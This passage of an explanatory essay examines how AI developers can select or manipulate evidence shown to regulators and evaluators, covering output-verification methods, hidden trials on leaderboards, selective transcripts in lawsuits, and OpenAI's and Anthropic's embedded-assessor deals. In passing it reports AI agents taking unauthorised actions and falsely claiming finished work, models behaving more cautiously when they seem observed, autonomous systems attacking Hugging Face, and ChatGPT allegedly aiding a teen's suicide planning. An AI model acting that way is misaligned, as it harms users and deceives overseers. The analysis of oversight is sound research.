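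Many different texts have the same average surprisal, so a forger can aim for the right average without writing the right text. Once the seed is fixed, the claimed model would write almost only one text, and changing the temperature doesn't bring the compressed copy's output closer to it. For Qwen3-8B, the compressed copy's average Token-DiFR gap was 0.05 before the temperature change and 0.06 after it, compared with less than 0.005 for honest runs. Karvonen and colleagues suggest combining several checks, since each catches some changes that another misses.

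### Fingerprints of the model's internal activity

A second method, Activation-DiFR, uses the model's internal activations, which carry more information than the tokens it picks. While the model runs, the developer multiplies the thousands of activation values by a random matrix that both sides know and records the resulting handful of numbers. The regulator runs the text through its trusted copy of the model, does the same calculation and measures the distance between its numbers and the developer's.

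This method needs no seed, and it detected 4-bit compression with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens. But it gives the regulator weaker evidence about where a text came from. The developer's lawyers could write 100 polite refusals by hand, feed them through the real chatbot and record the activations. Every fingerprint would match, even if the chatbot would never have written those words. Karvonen and colleagues therefore call such fingerprints proof of "reconstructability", meaning that the model could process this text and reach these internal states, though it may not have sampled the text.

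The weakness matters less in the commercial setting, because a company that runs a cheaper model to save money gains nothing if it must also run the expensive one to make the fingerprints. But a developer that wants approval for a weapons-safe chatbot would willingly pay for the extra run. Token-DiFR would catch the lawyers' refusals, because their wording would repeatedly differ from the tokens that the claimed seed selects.

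### Discarded outputs

A developer can still pass Token-DiFR after generating 50 answers to each request, each with a different seed, and submitting the safest one with its seed. The regulator's calculation will match the transcript because the claimed model did produce that answer at the claimed settings. The check leaves the developer almost no freedom once the seed is fixed, but a developer that chooses its own seeds can try as many as it likes. Activation fingerprints would also match for the submitted answers, and neither test would detect the 49 discarded answers to each request.

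If failures are common and the developer discards them, the tests that compare whole sets of answers could show a difference, because the trusted copy's answers would include some failures. But the regulator couldn't tell from the result whether the developer had discarded answers, used a stricter system prompt or run another model.

A regulator with a trusted copy of the model can run the developer's 100 requests itself, as many times as it likes, and count the failures. This gives a failure rate for those requests that doesn't depend on the submitted answers, though the developer still chose the requests.

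## Hidden selection on public leaderboards

Even if the regulator reruns the chatbot, it tests only the version the developer submitted. The developer may have privately tested dozens of versions and submitted the one with the best score. The versions could be different checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) or one checkpoint with different system prompts. The best-documented cases come from public leaderboards, most of which rank models by capability or user preference, not by safety.

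### Private trials on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, began as a university research project in 2023. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A)/400))

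A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of its contests, and one with a 17-point lead should win 52%.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied two million contests between 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some developers could test several unreleased versions under anonymous names, see the scores privately and publish only the score they preferred. To identify these developers, they collected about 5,800 contests from the site between January and March 2025. They counted 27 anonymous models from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that read images.

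The researchers couldn't see the hidden versions' scores, so they don't know how much Meta gained. They ran a simulation to estimate the possible gain, but their figures conflict. In their summary, testing ten versions raises the best score by about 100 points, while in their main text, testing 20 raises it by about 50. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 is 1.87. A 100-point gain from ten versions would therefore require a standard deviation of about 65 points, while a 50-point gain from 20 would require about 27.

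A test on the real site gives firmer evidence. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard. In March 2025 they submitted two copies of Cohere's model Aya-Vision-8B without telling the site that they were identical. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

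The identical copies' scores each had a margin of error of about 21 points, so a gap of 17 is ordinary chance variation. But a developer that can hide the lower score can use this variation to make its model look better. With errors of this size, the highest score among 27 identical copies would be about 22 points too high on average.

### The operator's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the simulated gain came from an arbitrary choice of how much the scores varied. In LMArena's own simulation, which started from real votes, testing 50 versions raised the best score by only about 11 points after 3,000 votes. LMArena says that any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for, and that it published its testing policy in March 2024.

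The operator's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, gives two reasons why the best version may score higher. It may be better, in which case the developer has used the leaderboard to find a better model for its users. Or it may have been lucky, but the gain from luck shrinks as new votes come in. The error in a score is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes, so four times as many votes would halve that gain.

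The operator's argument about the 100 points is the stronger one. Even so, a gain of 11 points could move a model up several places where scores are close, as they were around the two identical copies.

Testing several versions and choosing the best also doesn't help users if the developer releases a different one. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operator said that Meta's Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. The operator then added the version that the public could download. A regulator would have the same problem if a developer submitted transcripts from an unusually cautious version of its chatbot and released another.

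The site has changed some of its rules since then. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, a new calculation in July 2025 produced wider margins of error and more ties. Since September 2025, if a developer tested a model anonymously before release, the site has also labelled the model's score "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. LMArena had originally promised a label only for developers that tested more than ten versions at once.

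Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a developer could test at once, perhaps to three. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, includes neither measure. Developers can still test several unreleased versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a version during testing. They can't stop a test of a model that is already public, and Arena publishes the result.

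A developer that opens a model to Arena's users shortly before release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. Arena removes the score if the released model differs from the tested one. The April policy also let developers choose a system prompt for the test. A later version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, omits the sentence about system prompts but still allows private trials.

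### How many hidden trials a lead could survive

New votes can correct a lucky score on Arena, but many leaderboards use a fixed set of questions, so a lucky score stays. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, consider a developer that privately tests k versions of a model on such a leaderboard and submits the best. Outsiders don't know k, so Yang and Chen calculate how large it could be before the model's lead over a rival stops being good evidence that any of the versions is really better.

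How much a developer gains by choosing the best of several versions depends on how alike the versions are. Near-identical versions get mostly the same questions right, so a set of questions that happens to suit one will suit them all, and the developer gains little. If the versions make unrelated mistakes, each one gives the developer another chance at a high score by luck.

Let z be the lead divided by its standard error, and let r be the correlation between the leads of any two versions. Suppose every version is exactly as good as the rival. This is the case in which luck is most likely to produce a false lead. The probability that the best of k versions leads by at least z is then

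E[1 − Φ((z − √r × H) / √(1 − r))^k]

H is a draw from a standard normal distribution and represents the luck that all the versions share. Φ gives the probability that a standard normal draw falls below a certain value. Here it is the chance that one version's lead stays below z, given the shared luck, and its kth power is the chance that all k leads do. Subtracting this from one gives the chance that at least one version reaches z, and E averages over H. When r is 1, all the versions have the same lead, so the number of trials makes no difference.

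The correlation r comes from two others: ρ_w, between the scores of two versions, and ρ_b, between a version's score and the rival's.

r = 1 − (1 − ρ_w) / (2 × (1 − ρ_b))

For each assumed correlation ρ_w, Yang and Chen find the largest number of versions, k, that keeps the probability of a false lead at or below 5%. They call the result a sensitivity curve. In their example, k is 17 at a correlation of 0.56, so the lead would still be good evidence if the developer had tried up to 17 versions and every pair had a correlation of at least 0.56. It would not be good evidence if the developer had tried 27. The correlation has to be a minimum because an average could hide one unusual version among many near-copies, and that version would give the developer an extra chance at a lucky score.

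Yang and Chen also calculate how many independent versions would require the same lead as 27 related ones. The answer ranges from 5 to 19 in their scenarios and is lower when the versions are more alike.

Pooling questions from different tests can give the wrong correlation for a leaderboard score. Yang and Chen trained five versions of a small Qwen model and tested them on 14,042 general-knowledge questions and 1,319 maths problems. The versions' results had a correlation of 0.90 when all the questions were pooled, but only 0.46 when the two tests were weighted equally, as they are on the leaderboard. The correlation fell because the smaller maths test caused 91% of the random variation in the equally weighted score, and the versions agreed much less on maths. The estimate also depends on how the questions are resampled. When Yang and Chen resampled whole general-knowledge subjects instead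 of single questions, the correlation between scores rose to 0.92.

### The audit

Yang and Chen applied their method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their average score on six tests. They examined 394 claims from the leaderboard's older version that one model was better than the model ranked just below it. In 391 cases, the lead was too small to be good evidence even if the developer had tried only one version of its model. The median z-score was 0.17, and a model no better than its rival would lead by at least that much 43% of the time.

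When Yang and Chen assumed 27 hidden versions and a minimum correlation of 0.56, two of the other three leads failed the new test. The formula did not apply to the third because the rival was too similar to the submitted model, but a cruder correction that works at any correlation still supported that lead. The top-ranked model's lead, with a z of 2.61, would pass only if the minimum correlation were at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for errors in the other estimates. On the newer version of the leaderboard, a lead with a z of 3.01 passed every check.

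The figure of 27 comes from Meta's trials on Chatbot Arena, and the audit doesn't show how many versions anyone tried for the Open LLM Leaderboard. A lead that fails the test may still reflect a real advantage.

The method also assumes that the developer chose all its versions before testing any of them. It doesn't cover a developer that studies the results for one version and uses them to build the next. Arena makes this possible by giving developers conversation data from tests of their unreleased models. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a set of Arena-style prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that the test used only 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show what the model would gain on the Arena itself.

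### From rankings to safety scores

Several organisations now rank models on safety too. In October 2026, Arena's *Product Changelog* announced an Alignment Index, which measures how often AI agents take unauthorised actions, make false attributions or claim to have finished work they haven't. Arena compared 27 models using 90,000 real sessions. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that gives models higher scores for refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

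Leaderboard operators usually run the tests themselves, so a developer can't drop bad answers. But if a test is public, the developer can try many versions of its model on it and release the one that scores best. Four of the five tests in Artificial Analysis' index are public. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* makes this kind of selection harder by keeping its test questions private, and it publishes every result.

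Hidden selection matters most when scores are close. *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Arena also tested 15 open-weight models on 735 dangerous requests, five times each. The safest model complied in 3.6% of runs and the least safe in 44.2%, a gap far too wide to be explained by a lucky choice among similar versions. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) also reports large differences among the safeguards of four leading models. Testers broke the safeguards of two models for under $300 each, while those of the other two held.

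Choosing privately among versions inflates a safety score just as it inflates a preference score, but a developer that prepares its own submission has more to choose from. On Chatbot Arena, visitors write the prompts and the site collects the answers, so the developer can select only the model. The developer in the regulator's example can also select prompts and outputs. Its bundle is also fixed once submitted, while new votes on Chatbot Arena can correct a lucky result. And the regulator wants to know whether the failure rate is below some limit, not whether the chatbot is safer than a rival.

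Yang and Chen didn't study safety scores, but a developer could submit a sensitivity curve with one. Suppose the regulator wants evidence that the failure rate is below 5%, and the developer reports 32 failures on 1,000 independent requests. With a fixed limit in place of a rival, z becomes

(0.05 − 0.032) / √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000) ≈ 2.61

and r is the correlation between the measured failure rates of two versions. The result would remain good evidence if the developer had tried up to 11 unrelated versions, 17 with a minimum correlation of 0.5, or about 90 with a minimum of 0.8. The developer would have to say how many checkpoints and system prompts it tried. It could also supply each version's results on each request, so that the regulator could estimate the correlation.

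This formula assumes roughly normal scores, so it is inaccurate when failures are very rare. For a bundle with no failures, a simpler calculation works at any correlation. If the developer tried k versions that all have a failure rate of at least p, the chance that any of them produced a bundle of 100 with no failures is at most k × (1 − p)^100. With 27 versions, the regulator's 95% ceiling on the failure rate rises from 3% to 6.1%.

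The regulator can also work backwards to find how many hidden trials the developer could have run without invalidating the regulator's conclusion. A clean bundle of 100 transcripts is enough to rule out a failure rate above 5% if the developer tried no more than eight versions, and a rate above 10% if it tried up to about 1,900.

Choosing among whole versions therefore does much less damage than discarding single outputs, which removed the ceiling altogether. But the calculation holds only if the developer fixed the list of versions beforehand, ran each version once on all 100 requests, and kept or rejected the results as a set. The regulator could check that the list was fixed beforehand if the developer had registered its trials. A developer that reads the failures and rewrites the system prompt to prevent them could get a clean bundle on the second try, even if the chatbot still fails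 on many other requests.

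## Selected records in lawsuits and outside evaluations

When one side in a lawsuit submits transcripts that it chose, the other side can ask a judge to order it to hand over the rest. Outside evaluators cannot do this, so they must negotiate with the developer over what they see and what they may publish. Recent lawsuits and evaluations show how selection problems arise, but not how often. These cases became public because someone objected to missing records, and nobody counts the cases without an objection.

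### The New York Times's exhibits

In December 2023, the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for training models on its articles. One exhibit to its complaint contains 100 examples in which GPT-4 reproduced long passages of Times articles almost word for word. The Times had given the model the opening of each article and let it continue.

OpenAI objected to how the Times had obtained these examples. In January 2024 it said publicly that the Times had either told the model to repeat the articles or cherry-picked its examples from many attempts. The next month it told the court that the Times had paid someone to "hack" its products, and that this had taken tens of thousands of attempts. It argued that ordinary people don't use a chatbot this way. The Times denied hacking anything. It said it had prompted the model with the first few words or sentences of its articles, and that OpenAI was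 really objecting to what the tests had exposed.

Even if OpenAI was right about the number of attempts, the exhibits are strong evidence that GPT-4 had memorised the articles. If a model that had never seen an article could still guess each next token correctly half the time, which is a generous assumption, its chance of getting 300 tokens in a row right would be 0.5^300, or about 5 × 10^-91. Tens of thousands of attempts would still leave the chance negligible. In this respect the exhibits resemble the critic's single transcript discussed earlier.

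The number of attempts matters much more for estimating how often users receive copied text. If the Times kept 100 successes from 20,000 attempts, its success rate was 0.5%, and the rate for people who never paste in the start of an article could be far lower. OpenAI argues that its use of the articles is fair use, and courts weighing that defense consider harm to the market for the original work. A chatbot that almost never gives readers a Times article is presumably a weaker substitute for a subscription.

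Judge Sidney Stein let the main copyright claims go ahead in spring 2025. At that stage he had to assume that the Times's factual allegations were true, so he did not need to decide how many attempts the newspaper had made.

### Twenty million chat logs

Logs of real conversations can show what users receive, because neither side wrote the prompts for the lawsuit. The Times and the other news organisations suing OpenAI first asked for 120 million ChatGPT logs, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI drew the sample at random from consumer conversations between December 2022 and November 2024, and began removing details that could identify users.

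In autumn 2025 OpenAI proposed to search the sample of 20 million conversations and hand over only those that its search terms connected to the plaintiffs' works. It argued that this would protect users' privacy, and that 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. The news organisations wanted the whole sample, partly to answer the accusation that they had manufactured their evidence by hacking.

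On November 7, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who was handling evidence disputes in the case, ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. She refused to reconsider in December, and Judge Stein upheld her order on January 5, 2026. Wang found that even conversations without any copied text could be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence. She thought users were protected well enough by the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting who could read the logs. Stein rejected OpenAI's argument that she should have chosen the least intrusive option.

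OpenAI's filter would have left about 2,000 conversations, by the company's own figure. The plaintiffs could have calculated a rate, since they would have known the full sample held 20 million, but they couldn't have checked what the search missed. If 2,000 of the 20 million conversations contained copied text and the search terms found only 1,200, the plaintiffs would have underestimated the rate by 40%. With the full sample, they can design their own searches and read a random selection of the conversations that didn't match.

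The full sample can also support a claim that a kind of output is rare. If the output never appears in 20 million random conversations, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on its rate of about one in 6.7 million conversations. OpenAI could use that result against the Times, just as the Times could use the opposite result.

The order didn't remove every source of selection. OpenAI drew the sample, and it could draw only from conversations it still held. Earlier in the case, the plaintiffs had argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be more likely to delete their chats, a claim OpenAI called speculation. If the claim is true, even a random sample of the remaining logs would contain too few of those chats.

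### Failed prompts in Tremblay v. OpenAI

The novelist Paul Tremblay and several other authors sued OpenAI in 2023. They attached ChatGPT's summaries of their books as evidence that it had trained on the books. The plaintiffs acknowledged that the summaries contained some mistakes. OpenAI asked for the rest of their testing, including prompts that hadn't produced the result they alleged.

Two judges disagreed about whether OpenAI was entitled to see the authors' failed prompts. In June 2024, Magistrate Judge Robert Illman ordered the authors to disclose them. American law generally protects material that lawyers prepare for a case, but Illman thought the authors had given up that protection by putting some of the results in their complaint. In August, District Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín overturned this part of his order. She held that the prompts, which the authors' lawyers had written,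 revealed the lawyers' thinking about how to question ChatGPT, and the law protects such thinking especially strongly. The authors had to disclose only the prompts, outputs and account settings behind the examples in their complaint.

OpenAI therefore learned how to reproduce the successes but not how many attempts had failed. The number of failures matters more for summaries than for the Times's copied passages. A model trained only on reviews of a well-known novel could summarise it, so a few good summaries are weaker evidence that the model was trained on the book itself. If a record of every attempt showed that ChatGPT summarised obscure chapters correctly nearly every time, OpenAI would find it harder to attribute the summaries to reviews. A handful of successes among hundreds of vague or wrong summaries would support OpenAI's case.

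The ruling also gives submitters an innocent reason to withhold failures, so their silence is weaker evidence of bad results. A lawyer with no failed prompts might still refuse to disclose their testing to keep the method private. The protection is narrower for expert witnesses. Federal rules require most testifying experts to disclose the facts and data they considered in forming their opinions, so a party that wants an expert to rely on transcripts at trial may have to reveal more than it did in its complaint.

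### Quoted chats in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint quotes chats in which they allege ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. It also gives totals for his whole chat history, including 377 messages that OpenAI's moderation system had flagged for self-harm.

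In its November 2025 reply, OpenAI said that the family had selectively quoted parts of the chats that needed more context, and it gave the court the full transcripts under seal. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times over about nine months, that he had worked around its safeguards, and that his suicidal thoughts had begun years before he used it. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, responded that OpenAI was ignoring the most damaging exchanges, including those in the last hours of Adam's life.

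Both sides in this case have the full record, and the judge can read it, so neither side can hide a conversation from the other. The public has only what each side chose to quote or count. OpenAI's count of more than 100 referrals is also selective, because it omits the times ChatGPT should have referred Adam to help and didn't. Even 100 good answers would not offset a dangerous one. The quotations, if accurate, show that ChatGPT gave those answers, but the surrounding messages could change how a court judges them. Counting messages cannot settle whether the answers contributed to Adam's death.

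### Who controls what evaluators publish

Outside evaluators usually get access through a contract with the developer, and that contract also governs what they can publish. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Amodei said Anthropic would keep the right to redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable.

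Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a proposal starting by reserving the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, a law professor, expected companies to redact material for political and commercial reasons. A rule against hiding unfavourable findings doesn't fully address their concerns, because a company could leave a finding in and redact the evidence that makes it convincing.

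In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the negotiations behind these promises, who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Amodei had publicly said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". Radar Digital's account of the same story, *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), adds that Anthropic acknowledged approving new evaluators' reports, while OpenAI defended redactions as a way to protect confidential information.

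According to Reuters, the companies' main worry was that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals. The parties discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring an evaluator from working inside two companies at once. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. That request is reasonable if the problem is a security hole that others could exploit. The cases are harder when a company's most valuable secrets are also relevant to judging a model's risk, as one of Reuters' sources pointed out.

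METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested the participating AI developers' most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* and gave each developer a private report. The developers then approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public version.

### The evidence METR could not show

METR's next large assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, shows what readers lose through redaction and what they can still learn. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. Between August 12 and October 29, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's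 models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it intended the redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

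These redactions differ from the chatbot developer's discarded outputs because METR saw the evidence before Anthropic removed it. The chatbot case would be similar if an independent inspector had read all 5,000 of the developer's outputs, reported a conclusion and explained which outputs it couldn't show. The regulator would then have to trust the inspector's judgement instead of the developer's. METR's contract also let it disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

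Anthropic didn't stop METR from publishing a conclusion that many readers found alarming, so there is little sign that it used redaction to suppress bad news. But outsiders can't check how METR weighed the hidden evidence, and another evaluator might have read it differently. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to combine them.

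The published part of the analysis shows how much such choices can matter. On one combined measure of test scores, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny reports that the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other analyses of the data, and was 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. An evaluator that wanted to alarm or reassure readers could have reported only one of these figures. METR reported the spread and offered two explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to tests than its rivals' are.

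METR could also compare the private and public versions of a risk report that Anthropic had published in August, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how they differed. The public version reported a significant speed-up from AI, but still below a factor of two, while the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that an overall speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

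In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers of the public report alone had less reason to suspect this, because the public statement left out how close the estimate was to the threshold. The statement could therefore give them the wrong impression even if every word was true.

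### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

The dispute over OpenAI's evaluators is mainly about what they will get to see. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access", after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that testing only the finished model couldn't have caught that incident, which arose much earlier in development.

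On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The table draws on OpenAI's terms, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What OpenAI will provide |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, and behaviour that monitors flagged |
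| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Access for researchers who study models' internal workings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards | Checkpoints, training and test transcripts, and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | A handful of models, selected tests, and many transcripts from earlier runs |

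METR has the most freedom to choose its own sample. Within the agreed run, it can set its own priorities, search the records and design experiments, and it can look for failures that OpenAI's monitors missed. If it drew 10,000 transcripts at random and found no misbehaviour, the rule of three would give a 95% upper confidence limit of 0.03% for the rate of detectable misbehaviour in that run. The limit would not apply to OpenAI's other runs.

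Transluce can ask for more material during its six weeks at OpenAI, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers will at least know that certain records exist. Transluce can also run some of its own tests on the models. It hasn't said who will select the transcripts from earlier runs. It would learn much more about OpenAI's tests from a random selection than from one made by OpenAI's staff.

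Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. The team's material includes behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged. Those flagged cases leave out anything the monitors missed, but Apollo can also run its own tests.

OpenAI can ask the assessors to redact confidential information from their reports. It can't ask Apollo for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, but it can ask Apollo to remove evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo can't publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally confirms it, though it may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive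 its full findings. If Transluce publishes a favourable report on the released models, the public will therefore have no way to tell whether the internal ones did worse.

Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of its findings. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work. He welcomed the programme as a whole because OpenAI had set it up voluntarily, but concluded that it fell short of Altman's promise.

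### The objections and OpenAI's replies

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal messages. She told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots" (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). This matters for selection because an assessor can ask only for records it knows or suspects exist. An employee's remark about a strange test result could prompt a request the assessor would not have thought to make.

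OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and can ask OpenAI for statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, and had chosen those most important for assessing key safety claims. That may be true, but by choosing what to share, OpenAI also helped decide which claims the assessors would test.

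Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators before the company fired him and two other safety employees. NPR quotes his view that such audits work only if auditors have real employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by December, Apollo's head of research was complaining that OpenAI treated Apollo's assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale feared that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result.

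More access wouldn't solve every problem. Chiodo told Krywko that a million documents can be as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. But he and Edwards worried that evaluators who share an office with employees would become reluctant to criticise them. Transcripts that assessors generate themselves may also be skewed. Transluce found in August that models were more cautious when the user appeared to be an AI company employee. The effects were small on average, but an assessor testing from inside OpenAI might see slightly safer behaviour than customers do.

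Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, was less convinced by reading random samples of real use, because they can't reveal problems that haven't happened yet. A random sample of ordinary conversations is good for estimating how often known failures occur, but finding a new kind of failure usually requires deliberately looking for it.

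### Auditors under the White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have also agreed to hire outside auditors under a September 2026 accord with the White House. The accord contained four commitments but no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the White House published on December 3. By December 31, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety monitoring team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

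As of December 6, these commitments were voluntary, and the auditors' work had no deadline. None of the dated commitments specifies who will choose the records the auditors examine or whether the auditors can publish their findings. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor and giving it 100 transcripts that the company selected. OpenAI has presented its four November agreements as part of meeting its commitments under the accord. Those agreements at least let some assessors draw their own samples and disclose what OpenAI withheld.

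## Letting the evaluator choose the prompts

If the regulator writes 100 requests of its own instead of relying on the developer's 100 conversations, the developer can no longer pick the questions its chatbot handles best. If the chatbot refuses every blunt request but fails on one in ten written as fiction, the developer could submit 100 blunt requests and show no failures. A regulator that writes 20 of its 100 requests as fiction has an 88% chance of seeing at least one failure, as long as it gets the chatbot's first answer to each.

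The regulator could also draw its requests at random from a larger collection, such as a sample of what customers ask. If it received 100 honest answers and all were clean, the 3% ceiling would apply to the whole collection.

The developer also can't prepare for requests it has never seen. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes what can happen when a company knows the questions. According to a 2025 Reuters report, Meta monitored the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam adverts in its public Ad Library. Meta then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams it found, which was cheaper than checking all its adverts. A developer that has seen a regulator's requests can prepare for them too, so each test needs new ones.

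### What the developer still controls

If the regulator sends its prompts to the developer and waits for the answers, the developer can still rerun every failure, add a strict system prompt for the test, or use a more cautious model. Tests for model substitution catch some swaps. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that 7 of 28 services reselling access to language models were inconsistent with the models they claimed to offer. But these tests need a trusted reference, which the regulator lacks for an unreleased chatbot. OpenAI's outside assessors can run some of their own tests, but they too depend on the company to supply the models.

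Most research on this problem concerns fairness audits of classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories, such as people who should or shouldn't get a loan. The auditor typically measures the gap between two groups' approval rates. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues calculate how few answers a dishonest company must change to pass. If the true gap is d, the auditor tolerates a gap of ε, and the smaller group has n people in the test, the company must change at least

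(d − ε) × n

answers. In a test of 400 people split evenly between the groups, two changed answers can hide a gap of one percentage point.

Failure rates are just as easy to manipulate. If the chatbot fails on 20 of 400 requests and the regulator tolerates a 1% failure rate, the developer needs to replace only 16 answers to meet that limit.

### Why one source of answers isn't enough

Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, prove that an auditor who can only use the company's audit interface can't detect answers the company altered to pass, however many questions the auditor asks. The company knows the questions and the pass mark, so if any set of answers would pass, it can send that set. An honest company with a fair system could have sent the same answers. If no set would pass, every company fails and the test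 is useless.

This argument doesn't depend on the system being a classifier, so it applies to chatbots too. It generalizes the earlier point that filtered refusals can look exactly like those of a safer chatbot. Sending requests one at a time would make a fairness result harder to fake, because the developer would have to answer before seeing all the questions. But it would do little to protect a safety test, because the developer can replace each bad answer as it appears.

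### Comparing two sources

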